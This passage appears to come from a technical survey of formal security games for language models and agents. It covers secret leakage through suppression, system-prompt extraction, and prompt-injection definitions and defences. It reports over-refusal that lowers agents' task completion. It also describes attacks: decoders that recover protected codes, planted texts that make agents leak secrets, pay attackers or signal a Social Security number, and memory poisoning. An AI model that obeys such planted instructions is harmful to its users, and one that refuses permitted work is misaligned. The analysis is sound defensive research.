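3. The adversary outputs a guess b′, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no.
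4. The adversary wins if b′ is the true answer, φ(c).

Half of the codes are above 49, so a coin flip wins half the time and the advantage is 2 · Pr[win] − 1. Fairoze and colleagues define only the accuracy, Pr[win], which can mislead when one answer is more common. If the question is "Is the code 42?", an adversary that always says no is right 99% of the time. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!*, a survey of games about training data, give a formula that works for any baseline G:

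advantage = (Pr[win] − G) / (1 − G)

G is the success rate of someone who has no access to the model. With G = 1/2, this is the usual formula. With G = 0.99, an adversary that always answers "no" scores 0.

This game doesn't need a ban on asking for the code. The contexts differ only in the code, which satisfies the equal-leakage rule, and a model that reveals the code when asked directly has a real failure. Fairoze and colleagues do restrict the prompts, but they do so to test whether the code affects replies to harmless requests that the model should answer.

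### The optimal adversary

Their adversary does most of its work before it contacts the target.

1. It writes many contexts of its own, half with codes above 49 and half with codes below 50.
2. It runs the public model on each of them with a random allowed prompt, and records the replies.
3. From these records, it estimates how likely each reply is when the answer is yes and when it is no.
4. It queries the target k times.
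5. It multiplies the estimated probabilities of the k replies, once for yes and once for no, and picks the answer with the larger product.

Suppose the code is either 37 or 64, and the adversary asks for lists of random numbers. In tests from its own account, 60% of the lists include 37 when the code is 64, but only 2% do when the code is 37. The target then produces three lists without a 37. This has probability 0.98³ ≈ 0.94 if the code is 37 and 0.4³ ≈ 0.06 if it is 64, so the adversary guesses 37.

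This adversary isn't optimal in general, although Fairoze and colleagues call it that. Multiplying the probabilities treats the replies as independent once the answer is known, but they all depend on the same code, and many codes share an answer. Suppose the question is whether the two digits add up to an even number. One reply reveals whether the first digit is even, and another reveals whether the second is. Together they determine the answer, but each reply is equally likely under yes and no, so the two products are equal and the adversary has to guess. A better adversary would compute the product separately for every code and then average over the codes that share an answer. If one answer is more common, it should also take that into account. This doesn't weaken the experiments, because an adversary doesn't have to be optimal to show that a system leaks.

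### What eight models gave away

In April 2026, Fairoze and colleagues tested eight proprietary models with codes of one, two, four and eight digits. They used 18 kinds of request, including lists of numbers, recipes, quizzes and short paragraphs. For each model and code length, they drew 1,000 random codes and collected ten replies to each kind of request for each code. They then trained small language models to infer each digit from the replies, and tested these decoders on a held-out tenth of the sample.

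When they simply asked for the code, in 160 direct requests across the eight models, no model revealed it. The decoders did much better.

| Secret | Model | Recovered | By chance | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One digit | GPT-5.4 nano | 37% | 10% | 0.30 |
| Two digits | Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 1% | 1 |
| Four digits | Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 0.01% | 0.82 |
| Four digits | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44% | 0.01% | 0.44 |
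| Eight digits, each digit scored separately | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 10% | 0.34 |

The 82% came from an adaptive adversary that infers one digit at a time and uses its guesses to choose the next request. With fixed requests, the figure was 44%. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, though, adapting lowered recovery from 44% to 23%. As a control, the team trained the same decoders on shuffled codes, and the decoders' advantage was at most 0.02.

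Two models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, resisted the attack. Fairoze and colleagues write that neither exceeded chance at four digits or more. But they also report that every model except GPT-5.4 nano, including Grok 4.1 Fast, revealed the first digit of an eight-digit code more than 30% of the time. The figure for GPT-5.4 nano was 19%, which may be luck. Each result is the best over many combinations of request, decoder and number of queries. With about 100 test codes, the best of many random guessers could plausibly get 19% right but is very unlikely to reach 30%.

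How much leaks depends heavily on which prompts are allowed. With two-digit codes, requests for lists of numbers leaked the most, and open-ended writing leaked almost nothing. An evaluator who allowed only open-ended writing would have found these models safe. But shorter secrets can leak through ordinary conversation. In a separate test with single-digit codes and real users' prompts, a decoder recovered the code from Claude Opus 4.6 61% of the time, even after the researchers deleted every digit from the replies.

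The attack depends on two main assumptions. The adversary must know the secret's length, because each decoder outputs a fixed number of digits, and the operator must have told the model which value to protect. The decoder cannot recover the secret if the model has only a general instruction to be discreet. The adversary also has to know which model it faces and be able to practise on it. At August 2026 prices, the practice queries for a two-digit code cost about $134 for Claude Opus 4.6, and those for the adaptive four-digit attack about $5,000. The adversary pays this once and can use the decoder against every user of that model.

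Recovery was much lower in a more realistic setting. When the researchers put a four-digit code into a memory file among other numbers, a decoder recovered it from Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.2% of the time. That is 115 times the chance rate, but the advantage is only 0.012.

Fairoze and colleagues also tested an active adversary who injected instructions. These instructions made agents built on two of the models signal a Social Security number through an innocuous feature of their replies.

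### How hiding a secret reveals it

Fairoze and colleagues suggest that *suppression* causes the leak. A model that must not reveal 42 avoids saying 42, even where the number would be harmless, and the gap shows up in its lists of random numbers. They measure suppression as

1 − (how often the model says the secret) / (how often it would by chance)

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.63 with two-digit codes, so it said the protected number about 37% as often as chance would predict.

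Several results support this explanation. When the context held other numbers of the same length, the decoders recovered only the protected one. Models that suppressed more also tended to leak more, with a rank correlation of 0.95. But that correlation mostly reflects the difference between the leaky and resistant models, and is weak evidence about the order within the leaky group.

The decoders always recovered the first digit of Gemini 3.1 Pro's eight-digit codes. Avoiding the exact secret can't fully explain this, because there are 100 million eight-digit codes and avoiding one of them would hardly change how often the model's numbers start with a given digit. The model must be changing its choices more broadly, perhaps by avoiding numbers that start like the secret.

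Stricter confidentiality instructions can increase leakage. A decoder trained with the standard instruction read 43% of Claude Opus 4.6's digits under that instruction, 64% under a long formal confidentiality policy and 5% under a single casual line. The 5% may understate the leak, because the researchers never retrained the decoder for the casual line. But the model also suppressed the code much less under casual wording, and that measurement doesn't depend on a decoder. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily under every wording.

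Models can also leak secret words. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, 2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A reader, usually the same model, then saw two stories written with different secrets and had to pick the one that went with a given word. Llama 4 matched 79.3% of its own stories correctly, an advantage of 0.59, although the secret word never appeared in any story.

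Holtzman and West then told the models to avoid anything associated with the word. With "patience" as the secret, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about a man who smashes plates and drives too fast. GPT-5.4 now picked the right story only 8.8% of the time. The stories still revealed the secret, because an adversary that reversed these answers would be right 91.2% of the time, which gives an advantage of |2 · 0.088 − 1| ≈ 0.82. A real adversary could practise on words of its own and discover that it needs to reverse its answers.

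Short jokes leaked no measurable information about the secret word, because the models reused a few stock jokes. Claude Opus 4.6 told the same joke for 11 of the 15 secret words.

### From error rates to advantage

Many studies report a *true-positive rate* (TPR), how often the adversary says yes when the answer is yes, and a *false-positive rate* (FPR), how often it says yes when the answer is no. If the two answers are equally likely, the advantage is TPR − FPR, and the adversary is right with probability ½ + ½ · (TPR − FPR).

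Fairoze and colleagues used these rates in a test with memories, which were facts about a user such as health conditions and financial events. The challenger put 15 randomly selected memories into Claude Opus 4.6's context, and the model wrote emails and similar texts. The adversary then guessed whether a particular memory was in the context. A trained decoder had a true-positive rate of 0.638 and an advantage of 0.319. Its false-positive rate was therefore 0.638 − 0.319 = 0.319, and if the memory were in the context half the time, the decoder would be right about 66% of the time.

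They compared it with a judge, the language model DeepSeek-R1, which read the text and looked for the memory in it.

| Adversary | TPR | FPR | Advantage | Correct at even odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained decoder | 63.8% | 31.9% | 0.319 | 66% |
| Same decoder, more cautious | 14.0% | 2.4% | 0.116 | 56% |
| Judge that reads the text | 8.2% | 2.4% | 0.058 | 53% |

For rare facts, the cautious decoder may be more useful to an attacker. Suppose the contexts of 100 out of 10,000 users mention a certain illness. The first decoder would flag about 64 of those users and 3,158 others, so only 2% of its flags would be right. The cautious decoder would flag about 14 of them and 238 others, so nearly 6% of its flags would be right. A single advantage figure doesn't show this difference, so evaluators should publish both error rates.

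Some of the wins may be trivial. In one example, the model wrote an email explaining a change in someone's productivity and mentioned four days of leave for a court case, which was relevant to the task. Both the decoder and the judge detected that memory. Only the decoder detected a second memory, about books on adoption, which the email never mentioned. The game counts both as leaks, though an operator would probably want the email to mention the leave. An equal-leakage rule could exclude that disclosure from the wins.

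### A judge that reads only the text

An evaluator who used only the text judge would have reported an advantage of 0.058 for a system that leaks at least 0.319. The judge is one possible adversary, so its score is a lower limit on the leak.

A judge that searches for the secret itself can rank systems in the wrong order. Suppose two models each hold a two-digit code and write 200 random two-digit numbers. The first ignores its code, so its output reveals nothing, but it will include the code by accident with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%. The second never writes its code, so a decoder can narrow down the code by checking which numbers are missing. The judge will usually fail the first model and always pass the second.

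In *Whispers in the Machine*, Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues (2024) say a leak occurs when a secret string appears in output the attacker can see. They chose this definition because people disagree about what counts as sensitive, but anyone can check for a string. They call it a conservative lower bound because a system that can't protect a fixed string is unlikely to protect anything subtler. The definition works well for showing that a system fails, and each of the ten agents they tested failed against at least one of 14 attacks. But a system can pass this test and still leak, as in Holtzman and West's experiment, where every story would pass.

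### Telling two system prompts apart

Sternak, Runje and colleagues (2025) had already based a definition on indistinguishability in *Automating Prompt Leakage Attacks on Large Language Models Using Agentic Approach*. The adversary knows two system prompts, the original and a sanitised version without the sensitive details. It questions a model that has been given one of them and must say which. Its advantage is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, as above.

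This is more demanding than the game with random codes in one respect, because someone who already suspects what the secret is must be unable to confirm it. As with the contract assistant's price, Sternak and colleagues recommend replacing each secret with a plausible fake instead of deleting it.

GPT-4o mini played the assistant of an invented car company, with secret discounts for Europe and Croatia in one prompt and for the USA and Texas in the other. The adversary's advantage was 0.65 without defences, 0.225 with a more careful prompt and 0.1 with an additional model that filtered the replies. With 40 trials per prompt, an advantage of 0.1 is a difference of four trials. If the adversary recognised the original prompt four times in 40 and never mistook the sanitised prompt for it, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of recognising the original would run from about 3% to 24%.

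Sternak and colleagues require the advantage to stay small no matter how much effort the adversary makes. Hardly any useful system could meet this standard, so the definition needs a query budget. Suppose a certain kind of reply appears 55% of the time with one prompt and 45% with the other. One query gives an advantage of 0.1, but after 1,000 independent queries, an adversary that guesses based on whether that kind of reply appeared more than half the time is right more than 99.9% of the time.

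*PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024), a slightly older defence, is designed to make the two cases hard to tell apart. It compares the probability the model assigned to each reply with typical values for replies written with and without the system prompt. If the reply seems to depend on the prompt, PromptKeeper discards it and generates another with a harmless dummy prompt.

Jiang and colleagues use a dummy reply rather than a simple refusal, because a refusal can leak the secret. In their example, the system prompt limits emails to 100 words. An attacker gets the model to state a guess at the limit, and the system refuses only when the guess is close. The refusals then act as an oracle for the secret. A dummy reply avoids this signal, but it may introduce a subtler one if the model suddenly stops following its real prompt.

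The attackers' reconstructions of the prompt were scored for similarity to the original. On Llama 3.1 8B, direct attacks scored 91.0 without a defence and 73.1 with PromptKeeper. They scored 73.2 against a model with no system prompt, so 73 is roughly the baseline and PromptKeeper removed nearly all of the measurable leak. *Just Ask* (2026) found that telling four newer models not to reveal their prompts lowered similarity by only 6.0% on average, and that warning them about specific attacks lowered it by 18.4%, from 0.719 to 0.587. Without a baseline, these figures compare the defences with each other but don't show how much an attacker learned.

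PromptKeeper's test aims to let through at most 5% of leaking replies. If it lets through exactly 5%, and the replies are independent, an attacker who provokes 20 leaks has a 64% chance of receiving at least one. Jiang and colleagues tried it on only two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Holtzman and West found no leakage from Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but 84% correct matches with a 70-billion-parameter one, so results on small models may not carry over to larger ones.

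### Where the chosen-ciphertext parallel bends

In the CCA2 game, the adversary can still make decryption queries after seeing the challenge, but only on other ciphertexts. In the context game, the target uses the hidden context for every reply, so a ban on queries that involve the challenge would rule out every query.

The context game also has no equivalent of decryption. An attacker can practise on contexts they wrote themselves, but this is like encrypting with a public key, which even a chosen-plaintext attacker can do.

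The game is closer to the *left-or-right* game in *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1997). In that game, the adversary submits many pairs of messages. A hidden bit determines whether the oracle encrypts the left message of every pair or the right one, and the adversary has to work out which. For a language model, the two possible oracles are the same model with context c₀ and with context c₁. The main difference is that the contexts stay fixed while the adversary varies the prompt.

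The comparison helps because Bellare and colleagues worked out how much the extra queries can matter. If no adversary has an advantage above ε with a single challenge, none has an advantage above q · ε with q left-or-right queries. An adversary can come close to this limit. If an otherwise perfect scheme sends each message unencrypted with probability 1/1,000, the advantage is 0.001 with a single challenge and about 0.63 with 1,000 queries.

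The same limit applies to a model if the two contexts are fixed and every query starts a new conversation. Suppose an adversary says "c₁" 40 percentage points more often when all k replies come from c₁ than when they all come from c₀. If the replies are switched from c₀ to c₁ one at a time, at least one switch must change how often the adversary says "c₁" by 40/k points or more. Since the adversary knows both contexts and can generate the other replies itself, it can use that difference to distinguish the contexts in a game with a single reply. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use a similar sum in their analysis of Preempt, where the advantage for a prompt with several sensitive items is at most the sum of the advantages for the individual items.

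The limit fails if the challenger draws the context at random and the adversary has to answer a question about it. In the example with the sum of two digits, any single reply gives an advantage of 0, but two replies give 1. To extrapolate from one reply to many, an evaluator should therefore use fixed pairs of contexts. Even then, an advantage of 0.001 per reply guarantees nothing about an attacker with 1,000 queries.

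## Worked example: an agent that reads untrusted text

Someone attacking an agent may never talk to it. Suppose Alice asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. Anyone who can write that email, or a web page or file that the agent opens during the task, supplies part of what the agent reads. In a game that models this attacker, the adversary chooses that text and wins if the agent then does something Alice did not authorise.

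1. The challenger sets up an agent with Alice's request, her private data and some tools, and records which actions she has authorised.
2. The adversary practises on an agent of its own, up to a fixed number of queries.
3. The adversary submits a text. The challenger places it where Alice's agent will read it, as an email, a web page or the result of a tool call.
4. The challenger runs the agent and logs every tool call.
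5. The adversary wins if the log contains an action that Alice did not authorise.

This is a forgery game in which the adversary tries to forge an action and must choose the planted text before the run begins. The baseline is the failure rate when the challenger plants a harmless text instead.

The hard part is writing the list of authorised actions in step 1. Alice has authorised a payment, but she hasn't said to which account or for how much. Nobody wants to do this for every task, so researchers have looked for definitions that compare the agent with some standard of good behaviour.

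### Noninterference

The oldest such definition, *noninterference*, dates from 1982 and requires that the untrusted text have no effect on a protected outcome. With Alice's request and data fixed, the agent would have to make the same tool calls whatever the email contained, so an adversary could gain nothing by changing the email.

This is too strict for a useful agent, which has to pay the amount on the invoice. Noninterference is just as strict about secrets: it requires that nothing an outsider receives depend on the user's data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's availability. Its intended replies violate noninterference because they reveal when the user is free to anyone who requests a meeting.

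The traditional fix, *declassification*, adds a policy specifying what the system may release. Dongol objects that someone must write this policy for each task, and that it describes what the agent may release rather than what an injection adds.

### Naming the violations

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, keep the comparison between two texts but apply it only to specified violations. Their definition uses a test, Bad, that returns 1 if the agent's output contains a violation, and a leakage function L that returns whatever the agent may legitimately use from the text. An agent is secure at level ε if, for every efficient adversary,

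|Pr[Bad = 1 with the adversary's text] − Pr[Bad = 1 with a harmless text]| ≤ ε

whenever L gives the same result for both texts. The agent can therefore use the amount on an invoice, because the definition only compares invoices with the same amount.

AgentSecBench turns this into three games:

- In the instruction game, the user asks for a summary of a document, and a planted footer asks the model to output a marker string.
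- In the retrieval game, the context contains records from two customers, but the user may see only one customer's. The other record contains a secret string, and a planted comment asks for it.
- In the tool game, the user permits one tool, and a planted tool result asks the model to use a forbidden one.

The adversary wins if the output contains the marker, the secret string or the forbidden action. A program can check this exactly. Each attacked run has a paired control with the same request and permitted content but nothing planted. The measured advantage is the success rate in the attacked runs minus the rate in the controls.

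Alpay and Alpay compared five defences with no defence. *Delimiters* mark the untrusted text and tell the model to treat it as data. A *filter* replaces lines that look like commands to override instructions or that name forbidden tools. *Provenance gating* removes other customers' secrets, and *least privilege* removes forbidden tools from tool results. The last defence combines these measures. They tried each game's eight attacks on two models, so each count below is out of 16.

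| Defence | Instruction game | Retrieval game | Tool game | Average advantage | Planted target removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 3 | 15 | 0.375 | 0% |
| Delimiters | 1 | 9 | 11 | 0.438 | 0% |
| Filter | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.042 | 54% |
| Provenance gating | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0.333 | 33% |
| Least privilege | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.062 | 33% |
| Combined | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The last column shows whether a defence removes the marker, secret or forbidden action from the model's input or only instructs the model not to output it. The benchmark checks the input before the model runs. Delimiters never remove anything, so their success depends entirely on whether the model follows the instruction. If a defence removes the string, the model can output it only by generating it without having seen it in the input, and an auditor can confirm the removal without knowing anything about the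 model.

Delimiters helped in the tool game and hurt in the retrieval game, and the overall difference of 21 successes against 18 doesn't show that they make agents less safe. With 48 pairs, Alpay and Alpay's inequality for sampling error allows an error of about 0.39 in either direction at 95% confidence. The drop from 15 successes to none in the tool game is much more convincing.

The zero for the combined defence is nearly guaranteed, though, because that defence deletes strings that look like the markers, and a model is unlikely to output a marker it never saw. The result confirms that the deletion works on these strings, but not that it would stop an attacker who describes the forbidden action in other words. The instruction game provides even less evidence about the defences, since the attack never succeeded against the undefended models.

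The models were Qwen3 versions with only 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and the attacks were fixed in advance. A model that paraphrased the secret would score as safe. No tool ever ran either, so a "forbidden action" here is only a proposal. For real actions, Alpay and Alpay recommend a second check between the model and the tool, and bound the risk by

r · (q + (1 − q) · δ)

where q is the chance that the planted target survives the first defence, δ the chance that the model invents it anyway, and r the chance that the second check misses a violation. With q = 10%, δ = 0 and r = 5%, the risk is at most 0.5%. But q and r have to hold for the texts the adversary actually sends. An attacker who finds one wording that gets past both checks faces q = r = 1, and the bound is useless.

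### The same output with and without the injection

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, start from an ideal that needs no list of violations. Given an input with a planted instruction, the ideal model has the same output distribution as if the instruction were absent. Given a clean input, it behaves like the original, undefended model. Together, these requirements give

P_ideal(output | injected input) = P_original(output | clean input)

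This applies indistinguishability to the agent's behaviour, because an adversary who sees the ideal model's output can't tell whether the input was clean or injected. If the best possible advantage is ε, the injection can raise the probability of any event by at most ε. This bound covers every violation that exact markers miss, including paraphrased secrets.

The equation is useful in training because a developer who plants an instruction also has the clean input. Chen and colleagues train the model to prefer the original model's response to the clean input over a response that follows the planted instruction. The usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), also keeps the new model close to the original's behaviour on the injected input, which is the behaviour a defender wants to change. SecPO instead keeps it close to the original's behaviour on the clean input. They combine this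 with adversarial training, in which another model tries 240 injections for each example and keeps the most effective one.

None of this guarantees that the two distributions end up equal. For any single example, SecPO updates the model in the same direction as DPO but changes the step size, giving more weight to examples where the injection influenced the original model most. Experiments are needed to measure how close the trained model comes to the ideal.

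The table shows results for Qwen3.6-27B on three benchmarks for agents that use tools. Meta-SecAlign is the earlier defence that SecPO improves on.

| Measure | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo, fixed attacks that succeed | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, cases broken within 800 adaptive attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| AgentDyn, fixed attacks that succeed | 22.0% | 4.8% | 0% |
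| DTaP-Bench, fixed attacks that succeed | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
| AgentDojo, tasks completed without an attack | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |
| AgentDyn, tasks completed without an attack | 71.7% | 76.7% | 71.7% |

The improvement is large, and the agent kept its ability to do ordinary tasks. Both parts of the method contributed. In a separate test of instruction following on Llama 3.1 8B, adaptive attackers succeeded in 89.1% of cases with Meta-SecAlign, 29.2% after adversarial training with DPO, and 12.3% after adversarial training with SecPO.

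But the model is still some way from the ideal. Adaptive attackers succeeded in seven of 80 cases, although none of the 949 fixed AgentDojo attacks did. An evaluator who ran only the fixed attacks would have measured an advantage of zero.

In 75 of the 140 attacks that succeeded on DTaP-Bench, the agent also completed the user's task. The planted text often presented an extra action as a necessary step. A challenger therefore has to search the log for unauthorised actions even when the requested work looks fine.

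The ideal is also too strict for some tasks. Suppose a user asks for a translation of an email that contains a planted instruction. A faithful translation includes the instruction, so the adversary can distinguish it from a translation of the clean email, even though the model has done the task correctly. Chen and colleagues trained their model to disregard planted instructions, which is a different goal from processing them as data.

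Some attacks have no obvious clean version. For example, an attacker might file a false bug report that contains no instruction, and the agent might then install the attacker's package to fix the bug. Chen and colleagues consider such attacks an open problem.

### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

Dongol compares the agent with a *reference agent*, rather than comparing the same agent on two inputs. The method applies to agents in which a trusted planner turns the user's request into a fixed program, the *plan*, before the agent reads any untrusted text. A *monitor* then allows or denies each tool call. The reference agent runs the same plan under the same monitor, but its model never follows instructions in untrusted text. It still uses that text as data, so it can pay the amount on an invoice.

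A *leak* is a pair of possible values of the user's data, together with one text from the attacker, for which the attacker receives a different message depending on the value. An agent is *relatively secure* if, whenever it leaks a pair of values, the reference leaks the same pair, possibly in response to a different text. This definition uses the plan's own behaviour in place of the release policy.

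In Dongol's Meeting Reply example, Alice has told her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. The attacker's email tells the model to send the calendar but doesn't request a meeting, and the model sends it anyway. The attacker receives "Tuesday" if Alice is free on Tuesday and "Thursday" if she is free on Thursday, so the agent leaks which of the two calendars she has.

The reference would ignore the instruction and send nothing. But if the attacker had written a genuine meeting request, the reference would have sent the calendar too. The injection worked, but the agent is still relatively secure because the attacker could have gotten the same pair from the reference.

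In Reset Code, the agent also holds a code for resetting Alice's password, say 4821 or 7306. The planted instruction asks for the code, and the agent sends it. The reference never sends the code, whatever email it receives, so its messages are the same for 4821 and 7306. The leak exists only because the model followed the planted instruction, so relative security fails.

The result for Meeting Reply covers only the example's one injection. The definition can also accept an agent that leaks far more than its plan allows. Suppose the plan lets an outsider submit one guess at a four-digit code and replies whether it is right, and an injection makes the agent send the code itself. Under the plan, the attacker could already tell any two codes apart by guessing one of them, so the agent counts as relatively secure. Yet the attacker now learns the code every time instead of once in 10,000 attempts.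 Dongol's stricter *uniform* version requires the reference's input to be fixed without knowledge of the secret, and the agent fails it.

Removing a tool can turn a relatively secure agent into an insecure one. If the plan includes sending a secret to the attacker, an injection that reveals the same secret through another tool gives the attacker no new information. Once the monitor revokes the tool the plan uses, the reference no longer leaks the secret, so the injected leak counts as a violation.

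### Revoking tools at the first untrusted read

Suppose a plan reads Alice's account number, reads an email and shows her a summary. An injection could make the model fetch a web address that contains the account number. To prevent this, the monitor can revoke the fetch tool as soon as the agent reads the email. Dongol calls this a *fence* and proves that it works in general. An agent with a fence is relatively secure for every plan if the following conditions hold:

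- The monitor revokes every tool that an injection can call at the first untrusted read, and no trusted input gives any of them back.
- Each injection is a single tool call, whose result the agent doesn't store.
- The model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance, though the calls themselves may contain secrets.
- The run ends. For runs that may go on forever, the model must not be able to obey injections forever.
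- The attacker sees the contents and order of the messages that reach it, but not their timing or any denied calls.

The proof matches the two agents step by step. Whenever the real agent attempts an injected call, the monitor silently denies it and the reference agent waits. All other steps are the same, so the attacker sees the same messages from both agents. Isabelle, a proof checker, verified every step of the proof.

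The fence's protection depends on when the agent locks its tools. If the agent reads the email, then a secret, and only then locks its tools, an injection in the email can make it send the secret before the lock. Locking the tools between the two reads prevents this, but the injection can still make the agent send anything private that was in its memory at the start.

The theorem also assumes that ordinary software runs the plan, that every read and tool call goes through the monitor, and that a new session erases everything the model retains from untrusted text. A 2024 attack on ChatGPT's long-term memory broke the last assumption. A malicious page got the model to store an instruction, and in later conversations the model followed it and sent the user's messages to the attacker. In Dongol's model, the fence works again if the monitor treats the stored memory as untrusted text.

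Much lies outside the theorem:

- agents whose model chooses each action as it goes, because they have no fixed plan and therefore no reference
- tools whose replies depend on the call, such as a search engine run by the attacker
- models that decide when to obey by looking at a secret or at the monitor's responses
- injected programs that overwrite data the plan will later send
- leaks through timing, the number of messages or other side channels
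- systems of several agents
- mistakes in the plan
- harmful actions that leak nothing

The theorem doesn't involve probabilities either. It rules out certain leaks under its assumptions, but doesn't give a value for the attacker's advantage against an agent that slightly violates them.

A fence would also stop an agent from replying to the email it has just read. Asking the user for approval is more flexible, but the protection depends on what the user approves. If Alice approves the next use of the email tool, an injection can use that approval to send her private data. If she approves the exact message, an injected call can send only that message. Even then, an attacker who can see when the message arrives may learn whether it matches a secret. If the injected call tries to send the secret and the secret equals the approved message, the monitor allows the call and the message arrives one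 step early.

Dongol also examined spotlighting, which marks untrusted text much as AgentSecBench's delimiters do. If the marking is reversible, a worst-case model can respond to the marked text exactly as it would to the original. The defence is then secure only if we assume that the model treats marked text as untrusted.

### Actions that leak nothing

An attacker's text may make the agent send £1,000 to a thief without revealing any secrets. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) therefore adds *relative integrity*. For the same trusted inputs, every sequence of actions that the attacker's text can cause must be one that the reference would also carry out after reading some text. The order of actions and trusted inputs also matters, so delaying a payment until after the user cancels it can be a violation.

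Dongol's example is an agent that pays an invoice from an email and obeys whatever the invoice tells it to do.

| The invoice | What the agent does | Could the reference do the same? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| contains no instruction | pays the stated payee | yes |
| says to pay Mallory instead | pays Mallory once | yes, if an invoice names Mallory as the payee |
| says to pay Mallory as well | makes two payments | no |
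| says to delete the email | pays, then deletes the email | no |

The second verdict is right, even though Alice presumably didn't want to pay Mallory, because the weakness is in the plan that both agents share. The plan pays whoever the invoice names, so an attacker who can write the invoice can redirect the payment without an injection. If Alice wants to pay only known suppliers, the plan or the monitor has to check the payee.

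Confidentiality and integrity can fail separately. In EchoLeak, an email made Microsoft 365 Copilot put the user's data into the address of an image, which the user's software then fetched. In Dongol's model of the attack, relative security fails but relative integrity holds, because an honest email could have contained an image with the same address. In a banking task from AgentDojo, a bill contains an instruction to pay the attacker an additional fixed sum. The payment reveals nothing, so relative security holds, but the reference never pays twice, so relative integrity fails.

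An agent can also pass both tests when it shouldn't. Suppose a support agent asks a model whether a customer's email contains the right credential, and one planted claim always convinces the model. The agent passes both tests because the reference already reveals whether a guessed credential is right, and it sends the same reply to an honest customer. But an attacker can now use the same email to open every customer's record. Dongol's *relative robustness* rejects this agent because it requires the same reference runs to reproduce both the leak and the actions.

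Dongol replayed recorded model answers from Tensor Trust, an online game about attacking and defending prompts. A single 18-character input had got past 43 defences, which used 36 different access codes between them. Dongol selected these cases, so they can't be used to estimate how common the flaw is. The flaw disappears if ordinary software, rather than the model, checks the access code.

The fence theorem extends to relative integrity and relative robustness under essentially the same conditions. In the banking task, revoking the payment tool when the agent first reads untrusted text stops the attacker's payment, but it also stops the agent from paying the bill. A list of approved payees lets the agent pay the bill and blocks payments to anyone not on the list, though an injection could still make the agent pay an approved company twice.

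### An agent that refuses everything

An agent that refuses every request is perfectly secure by all of these definitions. It never outputs a marker, gives the same refusal with and without an injection, leaks nothing, and takes no action. The adversary has no advantage even in the game of Villa and colleagues, which counts a refusal as a failure. Relative security can't detect useful work that a fence blocks, because the reference loses the same tools.

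Task completion therefore needs its own test. SecPO's ideal provides one in its second requirement, that the model behave like the original on clean inputs. Chen and colleagues found that Anthropic's Opus 5.0 completed 70.0% of AgentDyn's tasks, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5, and they attribute much of the shortfall to excessive refusals.

An agent may work well on clean inputs but fail when its input contains something that looks like an instruction, so measuring completion on clean inputs isn't enough either. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a benchmark of 1,168 examples. In one, the user asks for a list of the universities in a passage that contains a planted question about which state Stanford University is in. A model that *executes* the question answers "California". One that *processes* it as data adds Stanford to the list, and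 one that *ignores* it leaves Stanford out. An ordinary attack test gives the last two the same score.

Hermon and colleagues define security as the share of examples in which the model doesn't execute the planted text, and fidelity as the share in which it doesn't ignore that text. None of the 48 configurations they tested did well on both. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest fidelity, 96.5%, but only 47.8% security. Meta-SecAlign raised its security to 99.3% but lowered its fidelity to 71.0%. The results for Llama 3.1 8B show that the defences also achieved security in different ways.

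| Defence | Executed | Ignored | Processed | Fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49.1% | 7.7% | 50.2% | 92.3% |
| ISE | 14.0% | 20.3% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| ASIDE | 5.7% | 24.7% | 39.6% | 75.3% |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 53.7% | 37.7% | 46.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% | 67.0% | 73.9% |

DefensiveTokens and Meta-SecAlign are about equally secure, but DefensiveTokens ignores the planted text twice as often.

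The definition of fidelity has a flaw, however. A refusal counts as neither processing nor ignoring the text, so a model that refuses everything scores 100% on both security and fidelity. The flaw also affects the comparison of real defences, as ASIDE has slightly higher fidelity than Meta-SecAlign although it processes the text far less often. Hermon and colleagues also define *safe processing*, the share of examples in which the model processes the text without executing it. A model that always refuses scores zero on safe processing, so it is the better measure to report.

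The conflict between the two goals may come partly from how developers train defences. Hermon and colleagues trained Meta-SecAlign further to prefer processing over ignoring, and ignoring over executing. On document editing, which the extra training didn't cover, the processed share rose from 43.2% to 80.6%, while execution stayed below 2%.

They also tested agents on 252 tasks with planted text in tool results. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 all had 100% security, with fidelity of 53.2%, 72.6% and 67.1% respectively. The undefended Llama models were worse on both measures, so comparing models doesn't show a trade-off between security and fidelity. But adding Meta-SecAlign to Llama 3.3 70B raised security from 72.2% to 98.0% and lowered fidelity from 44.0% to 31.7%.

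All these attacks were fixed in advance, so the security figures are higher than they would be against attackers who adapt. Meta-SecAlign on Llama 3.1 8B had 99.3% security against the fixed attacks, but Chen and colleagues' adaptive attackers broke the same combination in 89.1% of their cases.

How much fidelity to give up for security depends on the application. If a suspicious passage is harmful with probability α, dropping it is the cheaper choice when

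α > C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec)

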